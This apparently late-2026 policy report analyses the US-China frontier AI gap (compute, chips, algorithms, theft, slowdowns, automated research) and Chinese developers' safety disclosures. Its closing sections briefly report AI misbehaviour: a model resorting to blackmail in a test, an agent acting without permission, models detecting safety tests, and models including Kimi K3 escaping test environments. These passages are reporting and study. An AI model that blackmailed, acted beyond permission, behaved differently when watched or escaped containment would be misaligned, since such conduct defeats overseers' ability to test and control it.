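Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, three days before the report of its delays. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai has already achieved with a smaller model much of what it wanted from GLM-5.5. But models with three trillion parameters vary widely in ability, and Z.ai has a reason to promote a smaller model while it can't release its largest one.

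Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for DeepSeek. In October it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Some reports put the total at up to $15 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. DeepSeek could therefore afford far more compute than it has used so far, if it can find someone allowed to sell or rent it the chips.

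China also has enough capable developers that, as Gul argues, the failure of one or two would not remove it from the frontier. One of his examples is Meituan, a food-delivery company that released its LongCat 2.0 model in June after training it entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter within the month. Popularity there depends heavily on price, so the ranking doesn't place LongCat near the frontier, but it does show that a Chinese company can train a competitive model without Nvidia chips. However, having so many developers spreads a limited supply of chips across them, and training the largest models requires many chips in one place.

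### The gap in December 2026

In October, China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that the gap had narrowed to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the figure after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. According to the news site ChinaTechNews.com, their earlier figures were 9% for May and 6% for June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In late November, by contrast, the technology site Tom's Hardware warned in the headline of an analysis that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*).

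The 3% and nine-month figures are compatible. The 3% is a score gap measured in September, before the new rule, while the nine months is a forecast lag. A small score gap can also accompany a lag of many months if the tests are too easy to separate the best models. For example, the best model's lead over open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index grew when the firm switched to harder and more private tests in October.

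Other estimates from the same autumn put the gap at less than nine months. In September, Tom's Hardware reported on a Mozilla study under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told the newspaper that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

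UK AISI and CAISI ran the most recent government tests of a leading Chinese model in July. They tested K3, and only on hacking, so an estimate for December has to start from older measurements. If K3 was four to six months behind in mid-July, it matched the US models of January to March. If no Chinese model has clearly passed K3 since, the lag in early December is the age of those US models, about nine to eleven months. If Mozilla's four-month figure was right in September and Chinese models have not improved since, the lag is now six to seven months.

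Chinese developers were probably six to nine months behind the public frontier in early December, though independent tests of GLM-5.4 could raise or lower that estimate. Even a nine-month lag would be close to the roughly eight months that CAISI estimated in May, before the distillation crackdown and the November rule.

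## Forecasts from 2027: ways a Chinese developer could match or lead

A Chinese developer that is six to nine months behind can reach parity only by improving faster than the US companies for a long time, unless those companies slow down or someone steals their models. Few forecasters have estimated the probability of parity. Most who have written about it expect the gap to stay about the same or widen until at least 2028, mainly because of the chip shortage and because AI now helps with research at the leading companies.

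### What forecasters expect

Forecasts that China will "catch up" can mean that a Chinese developer will match the best US model, lead for a few weeks until the next US release, or stay ahead for a year or more. One excellent model is enough for a brief lead, but a lasting lead requires enough compute to keep producing such models.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. At the same conference, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the world's leading AI company was highly likely to be Chinese within that period, but that the main technical obstacle was a lack of advanced chipmaking machines. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because a company can take the lead through products and customers without a breakthrough.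 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same month that Chinese developers had shown they could get close to the frontier but not that they could invent something beyond it.

Independent researchers have mostly forecast the gap, without giving odds of parity:

- In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expected a substantial Chinese disadvantage in compute for at least the rest of the decade.
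- In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It considered the longer run much harder to predict.
- In November 2026 the technology writer Michael Parekh described the US lead as stretching from three to six months to nine, in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

In the trend lines that scaling01 drew in July, Chinese models overtake US ones in late 2027 on one index and never on the other. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an Associated Press report, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

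Any forecast of parity also depends on whether unreleased US models count. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is well above Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A Chinese model that equalled Fable 5.2 today would therefore match only the public frontier.

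Chinese developers may not all be aiming for the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and Beijing's priorities have led them to compete in other ways. Epoch AI, however, saw signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards the most capable AI.

### Chinese chips

Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, is China's best hope of replacing Nvidia. On 17 September 2026, its rotating chairman, David Wang, said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, the version for training, is three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also presented a design for linking up to a million processors. It plans a new generation every year through 2029,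 according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

Quantity is a bigger problem than launch dates. Huawei admitted in September that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Blablová and Rahman give its reported output for 2024 and its target for 2025. The later rows in the table are illustrative and assume that Huawei met the target and then doubles its output every year. The third column gives the equivalent number of Nvidia B300s, based on theoretical speed.

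| Year | Ascend 910 chips | Equivalent in B300s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | 30,000 | reported output |
| 2025 | 400,000 | 120,000 | reported target |
| 2026 | 800,000 | 240,000 | assumed doubling |
| 2027 | 1.6 million | 480,000 | assumed doubling |
| 2028 | 3.2 million | 960,000 | assumed doubling |

For comparison, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour, $40 billion would rent about 635,000 B300s for a year. Huawei's entire 2027 output would have about three quarters of that processing power. The table underestimates Huawei's output if its newer chips are much faster than the 910C, but Anthropic probably also pays less than the hourly market price and so gets more processing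 power than this calculation suggests.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was more pessimistic in December 2025. He expected Huawei to produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages can fall even if Huawei's output grows quickly, as long as Nvidia's grows faster.

Doubling every year would be hard to sustain. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei work, compared with about 90% at Taiwan's TSMC using a similar process. SMIC therefore needs almost twice as many silicon wafers for the same number of working chips. Huawei's early output also depended partly on TSMC, which is thought to have made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. TSMC has since stopped those shipments.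 Chinese factories may therefore be unable to expand production as fast as Ascend output grew up to 2025.

Memory could limit AI chip output even if SMIC improves. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips and is hard to make. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes it in volume yet. Huawei is shipping its own HBM but hasn't named the source. If it comes from foreign stock, Huawei will run out. If a Chinese factory makes it, what matters most is how many stacks that factory can produce.

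China's ordinary memory industry is doing much better. CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of memory chips in September. Kim (2026), writing in South Korea's Electronic Times, expects expansion at the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC to be the biggest uncertainty in the world memory market in 2027. CXMT's experience with ordinary memory should help it make HBM, but HBM also requires stacking and connecting the chips, which is a separate skill.

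Software makes Chinese chips harder to use for training than for serving users. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, which developers described in 2025 as unstable and badly documented. Huawei sent its own engineers to large customers to get their programs working. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to serve users and save their Nvidia chips for training. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a company can now train a good model on Chinese chips, but switching to them delayed DeepSeek's V4.

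Chinese chips alone are therefore unlikely to bring parity before 2029. The 960DT will need time to reach large data centres, and developers will then need months more to adapt their software and train a model on it. By the end of the decade, domestic chips could make China much less dependent on the US, but would still leave it far from having more compute than US companies.

### Better algorithms

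A developer that can't get more chips can try to use its existing ones more efficiently. This route has looked more promising since 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

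*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this limit also covers the later stages of training. One reply points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models, such as Fable, used more.

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations is five times larger than the rough estimate for Kimi K3, but it is within reach of Chinese hardware. Huawei's 910C has a theoretical speed of about 754 trillion operations a second. If developers achieve 30% of that in practice and train for 90 days, they need

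$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 7.54 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 57{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

This is about a seventh of Huawei's target for 2025. The difficulty is using that many chips on one model. As of July 2025, Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand chips, and dozens of Chinese developers share the supply.

Improvements after pretraining can also be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises figures from Kaplan that compare models on how well they predict text after pretraining and on Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost identical in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137, while o3, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 149. This is encouraging for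 Chinese developers, who began using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning soon after OpenAI did.

However, discovering better algorithms takes far more compute than one training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $160 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half. Most of Anthropic's other compute spending goes to experiments, other models and serving users. DeepSeek's planned $12 billion in new funding would pay for about 75 such runs but cover less than four months of Anthropic's compute spending.

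Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but fourfold in one of $10^{25}$. A developer with few chips may wrongly reject such a method after a small experiment. Epoch AI used a similar argument to explain why OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, made many of the most important discoveries, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models.

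A breakthrough could still give a Chinese developer the lead, though probably not for long. Rivals copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. US companies could copy a Chinese method just as fast and then apply it with more compute. To stay ahead, the developer would have to keep its method secret, which would be a big change for Chinese companies that now publish detailed technical reports.

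### Renewed access to foreign chips

The US government could also make it easier for Chinese developers to get chips by loosening the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, granting many licences under it, or allowing more chip sales to China. Renewed access to overseas data centres would help sooner than new Chinese factories, because a company can start using rented chips immediately.

Some Chinese companies already expect the current restrictions to slow them down. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). If Washington eased the restrictions early in 2027, these companies could make up some of the lost time.

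But access to the market doesn't guarantee a large share of it. In an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years because they earn more from each chip and can therefore outbid everyone else. If he is right, a Chinese developer would have to outbid them even without export controls. Looser controls would probably put China a few months behind again, as in mid-2026, and would lead to parity only if combined with something else, such as a breakthrough or a US slowdown.

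### Theft of a model or its recipe

A Chinese developer could match the leading US company immediately by stealing the weights of its best unreleased model. Until the US company released that model, the Chinese developer would also have a better model than anyone could buy. Keeping that position would be much harder, because the US company would still have the researchers and chips to go on improving the model, while the Chinese developer would need many chips just to run it. Moonshot had trouble serving K3, which it had designed itself.

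In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that if US companies soon train a model that can replace human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights.

A stolen recipe is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still has to collect the data and train the model. But if most leading models take fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, a large Chinese developer could reproduce one in a few months. That would make recipes more valuable to steal and export controls less protective after a theft.

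### A US slowdown

US companies could also give up their lead by slowing down. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), at the end of November Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI supported a slower pace without giving details.

How much a slowdown helps a follower depends on how long it lasts, how much companies slow down, and how many of them do. Suppose a Chinese developer is nine months behind and continues at its old pace. If all the US companies stop, it catches up in nine months. If they continue at half their old pace, it needs 18 months. A single wait of 14 days would reduce the gap by about half a month at most. If only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI or Google can take over the lead, and the gap between the countries may hardly change.

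Catching up would probably be harder than these figures suggest. A follower learns from the leader's published methods and, through distillation, from its models. If US companies released nothing new, Chinese developers would have to make more discoveries themselves as they approached the frontier. The US companies would also have the unreleased models they trained before the slowdown. A pause of a year or more could still let a Chinese developer take the lead and keep it for as long as the pause lasted.

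### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect a wider gap. The company with the best model and the most chips can assign more and better AI agents to research than its rivals can, which should help it build the next model sooner. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought these gains might be noticeable but not decisive, and warned that they could later widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

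The best evidence of a larger effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Xinzhiyuan, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on the company's internal index, up from about 15 before. The pace had increased by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

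Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their simpler methods give dates between July and December 2027, and one gives mid-2028.

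If they are right, even a short lag could leave a developer far behind. Suppose a US company reaches this point in mid-2027 and a Chinese developer does so nine months later. If the automated researchers work at five times the old pace, the US company will have made almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace in those nine months. The fivefold pace is an assumption, and a shortage of compute for experiments could keep the real figure well below it.

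Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress $P$ depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and research compute $C$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55} C^{0.45}$$

Once he allows for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. But that helps Chinese developers little, because they are even shorter of compute than of researchers. In this formula, a developer with the same labour as the leader and a tenth of the compute progresses at only 35% of the leader's pace. Chinese developers have kept up much better than that, presumably because they also copy and distil.

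The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raised an objection more favorable to China's prospects. OpenAI's rate of progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and no similar change was visible at Anthropic until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In that case, the acceleration would be a one-off gain from a method that Chinese developers already use, and there would be less reason to expect the gap to keep widening.

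In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. AI may have made a real difference only in the last few months, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely than the October report did.

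Chinese developers use AI in research too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke 2026), argues that many people in the West underestimate how far along China is, partly because its researchers use different terms for this work. For example, Moonshot used an early K3 to write kernels, which few people would call recursive self-improvement. If K3 was about as capable as US models from early 2026, Moonshot may be able to get some of the benefit that US companies were getting then. But it has far fewer chips to run its agents on, so it will probably gain less from an equally capable model.

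Qian's argument is a reason to assume that the follower also speeds up, but it isn't evidence that the follower speeds up as much as the leader. Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese AI might not yet be advanced enough to encounter the risks US companies were debating, which makes a Chinese lead in automated research seem unlikely.

### How the gap can grow while the lag shrinks

Suppose that a US developer starts six months ahead and then works at twice the old pace for a year, while a Chinese developer works at 1.3 times the old pace. These numbers are assumptions, though METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the first. The capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace, becomes

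$$6 + 12 \times (2 - 1.3) = 14.4$$

The calendar lag grows much less. After a year, the Chinese developer has made 15.6 months of old-pace progress. The first six months of that progress took it to the US developer's starting point, so it is now 9.6 months of progress beyond that point. The US developer covered the same distance in 4.8 calendar months, so it reached this level $12 - 4.8 = 7.2$ months ago.

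During the year, the two measures even move in opposite directions.

| Months since the start | Capability gap (months of old-pace progress) | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 22.8 | 11.4 |

For the first four and a half months, the Chinese developer reaches capability levels that the US developer passed before it sped up. The Chinese developer now moves faster than the US developer did then, so the lag falls from 6 months to 4.6. The capability gap grows by half over the same period, so an observer who looked only at the lag would wrongly conclude that China was catching up. The lag starts to rise only when the Chinese developer reaches the levels that the US developer passed at double speed.

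Parity requires equally good models on the same date, so the capability gap is a better guide to it than the time lag. At the old pace of about 15 points a year on Anthropic's index, the gap in the example grows from 7.5 points to 18 in one year. A Chinese developer would then be only about seven months behind, but US companies would have far more capable models.

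## Safety practice at Chinese developers up to September 2026

In 2026 Chinese developers were months behind US companies in capability, but they published far less about safety. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. The review is good evidence of what the companies publish but weaker evidence of what they do, because a company can test a model without publishing the results.

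### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives the total number of releases, the 31 with a published safety result for that specific model, the nine that had one by launch, and the 813 with nothing. The two middle rows of the table follow by subtraction.

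| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6% that most reports quote combines the first two rows of the table. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes it as the share of models "accompanied by" a published safety report. That is too generous, because only nine models had a test result at release, and a test result can be much less than a report. A result that arrives after launch is still useful to customers but comes too late for outsiders to object to the release.

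The 3.6% is also weak evidence about the most capable models. The nine companies released about 95 models each on average, so most of the 857 can't have been flagships, and the count goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT. Missing safety tests matter much less for a small model from 2022 than they would for Kimi K3.

The review covered only Chinese companies, so it gives no US figure to compare with the 3.6%. US companies probably don't publish safety tests for every model either, since they also release small ones. The AI Safety Index, which grades companies in both countries, is the nearest thing to a direct comparison.

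### Pledges, a framework and DeepSeek's tests

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Z.ai still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither had the French company Mistral, another signatory.

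In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed industry body, published safety commitments signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about how the models work. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

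In February 2025 the Chinese government launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the US. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, while giving AI a bigger part in its plans for economic growth.

The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk came from outside the big developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two kinds of threshold for models. If a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, its developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses a red line, which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development,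 deployment or both.

The laboratory then applied these thresholds to about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. The tests covered help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* pointed out that the choice of risks and the results resembled those of Western researchers.

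The framework shows that Chinese researchers knew how to do this work by mid-2025. A developer could have adopted it with few changes. But almost a year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had published a framework.

DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, in the supplement to its article in *Nature*. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on this supplement and on a disclosure page on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek used mainly public tests of whether a model gives harmful or biased answers. It judged R1's safety to be moderate on its own, about the same as that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and much better with a separate system that screens conversations for risky content. But that system runs on DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads R1 gets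 the model without it. The tests also mostly measured what R1 was willing to say rather than how much it could help an expert attacker.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six fields, using public documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company against a fixed standard, weighting the indicators as they liked, though not every expert graded every field. The institute averaged their grades in each field, then averaged the field scores. A C counts as 2.0 and an F as 0.

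| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
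| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The five US companies in the index average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, the highest and lowest US scorers, is twice the gap between the two averages, and both Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI. The effect on safety practice at the frontier would therefore depend heavily on which US company a Chinese developer overtook. The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, one of which developed the strongest Chinese model of July 2026.

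All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders test a model before release. The experts found "little to no substance to assess". However, they considered Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba with disclosing how often its models misbehave and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

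The trend was not encouraging. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported promising steps at some of the companies ranked below the top three and suggested they might narrow the gap by the next edition. Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, Z.ai had fallen from D to D-, DeepSeek had fallen from D to F, and Alibaba had stayed at D-.

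US practice was also getting worse in one important way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and in some cases a pause now depended on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. The gap between a Chinese developer and its US counterparts could therefore narrow even if the Chinese developer's own practice did not improve.

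### Content rules and catastrophic risk

Chinese developers put a lot of work into content safety because the law requires it. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to assess it first and register it with the authorities. The technical standard, TC260-003 from February 2024, lists 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A developer needs at least 10,000 filter keywords and 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

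Developers meet these rules by training the model on approved values and by filtering keywords, as ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains. The filters, like DeepSeek's screening system, are not part of the weights, so researchers can often get a less censored model by downloading the weights.

Some of this carries over to catastrophic risk, because a team that has taught a model to refuse political questions can use the same training to make it refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. But refusal tests don't measure what a model can do. To measure that, testers have to try hard to elicit the dangerous behaviour, ideally from a version of the model without safeguards, and compare the result with what an attacker could do without the model. Loss of control is even harder to test with a list of questions, because the danger may come from something the model does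 unprompted during a long task.

Official testing in China has mostly followed the content rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. The benchmark once included topics such as "Appeal for power", which is close to loss of control, but the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building another benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

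The AI Safety Index's experts thought the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They called leaving existential safety to government guidance "complete passivity". That guidance was also changing only slowly. Thorbecke says the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly added loss of control.

### Does little publication mean little practice?

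Companies that register a chatbot have to test its content safety, but they report to the regulator, not to the public, so a lack of disclosure clearly doesn't mean that a model wasn't tested. Many of the 813 models with no disclosure may have gone through hundreds or thousands of test questions. A lack of disclosure is stronger evidence that a developer didn't test for catastrophic risk, though there are several reasons to be careful with that inference.

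Some safety tests exist, but outsiders can't match most of the results to a model. In July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which presumably leaves two rated high. Most of the results were anonymous, though the developers may well have learned their own scores. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT published new results every quarter, while a rival Chinese safety benchmark had gone about a year and a half without an update.

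Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its answers give a little evidence of how much safety work goes unpublished. The experts credited it with some useful preparation for incidents and some protection against risks from using its own models internally, but it still failed in risk assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek chose not to use the survey to describe any unpublished work, though companies may have commercial or political reasons for staying silent.

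English-speaking readers also miss a good deal of Chinese safety research. *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit by the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. The host noted that no American outlet had covered the opening of a safety institute at China's top university. But the database covers the whole country, and a university paper on deception doesn't show that Moonshot tested K3 for it.

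The AI Safety Index favours Western ways of reporting. Its indicators include the EU's code of practice, reports to the G7 and published whistleblowing policies, which Chinese companies have little reason to care about. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a guide to Chinese rules, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. A rough check suggests that the bias is small. The three leading US companies are on average about 1.6 points ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba across all six letter grades, and 1.4 points ahead when the two fields most affected, governance and information sharing, are left out.

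Publishing safety test results can also make US companies look good. Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, argues that frightening safety reports work as advertising because readers assume a dangerous model is an advanced one. It says Anthropic's report on a model that resorted to blackmail got more attention than a normal product launch. Such publicity gives companies a reason to publish test results, though they still have to run the tests.

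The best way to avoid the problem is to look at how models behave when outsiders test them. In November 2025, TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported results, given as percentages, from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing.

| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99 | 100 |
| MiniMax M2 | over 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94 | 87 |
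| Qwen VL 32B | 94 | 84 |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 42 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 87 | 32 |

MiniMax matched Anthropic, so a Chinese developer can evidently build strong refusals. The two Qwen models' results differed greatly, which suggests that safety practice was uneven even within Alibaba. But results like these depend heavily on which jailbreaks the testers try. In CAISI's tests two months earlier, DeepSeek's models had complied with nearly all malicious requests. Holistic AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference between its results and CAISI's.

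Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. In The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Clement Neo of Neo Research said that Western labs had invested heavily in alignment research on this problem, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability. But in his study, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised tests most often, at nearly 80%.

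Containment has been a problem in both China and the United States. The US firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also done, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

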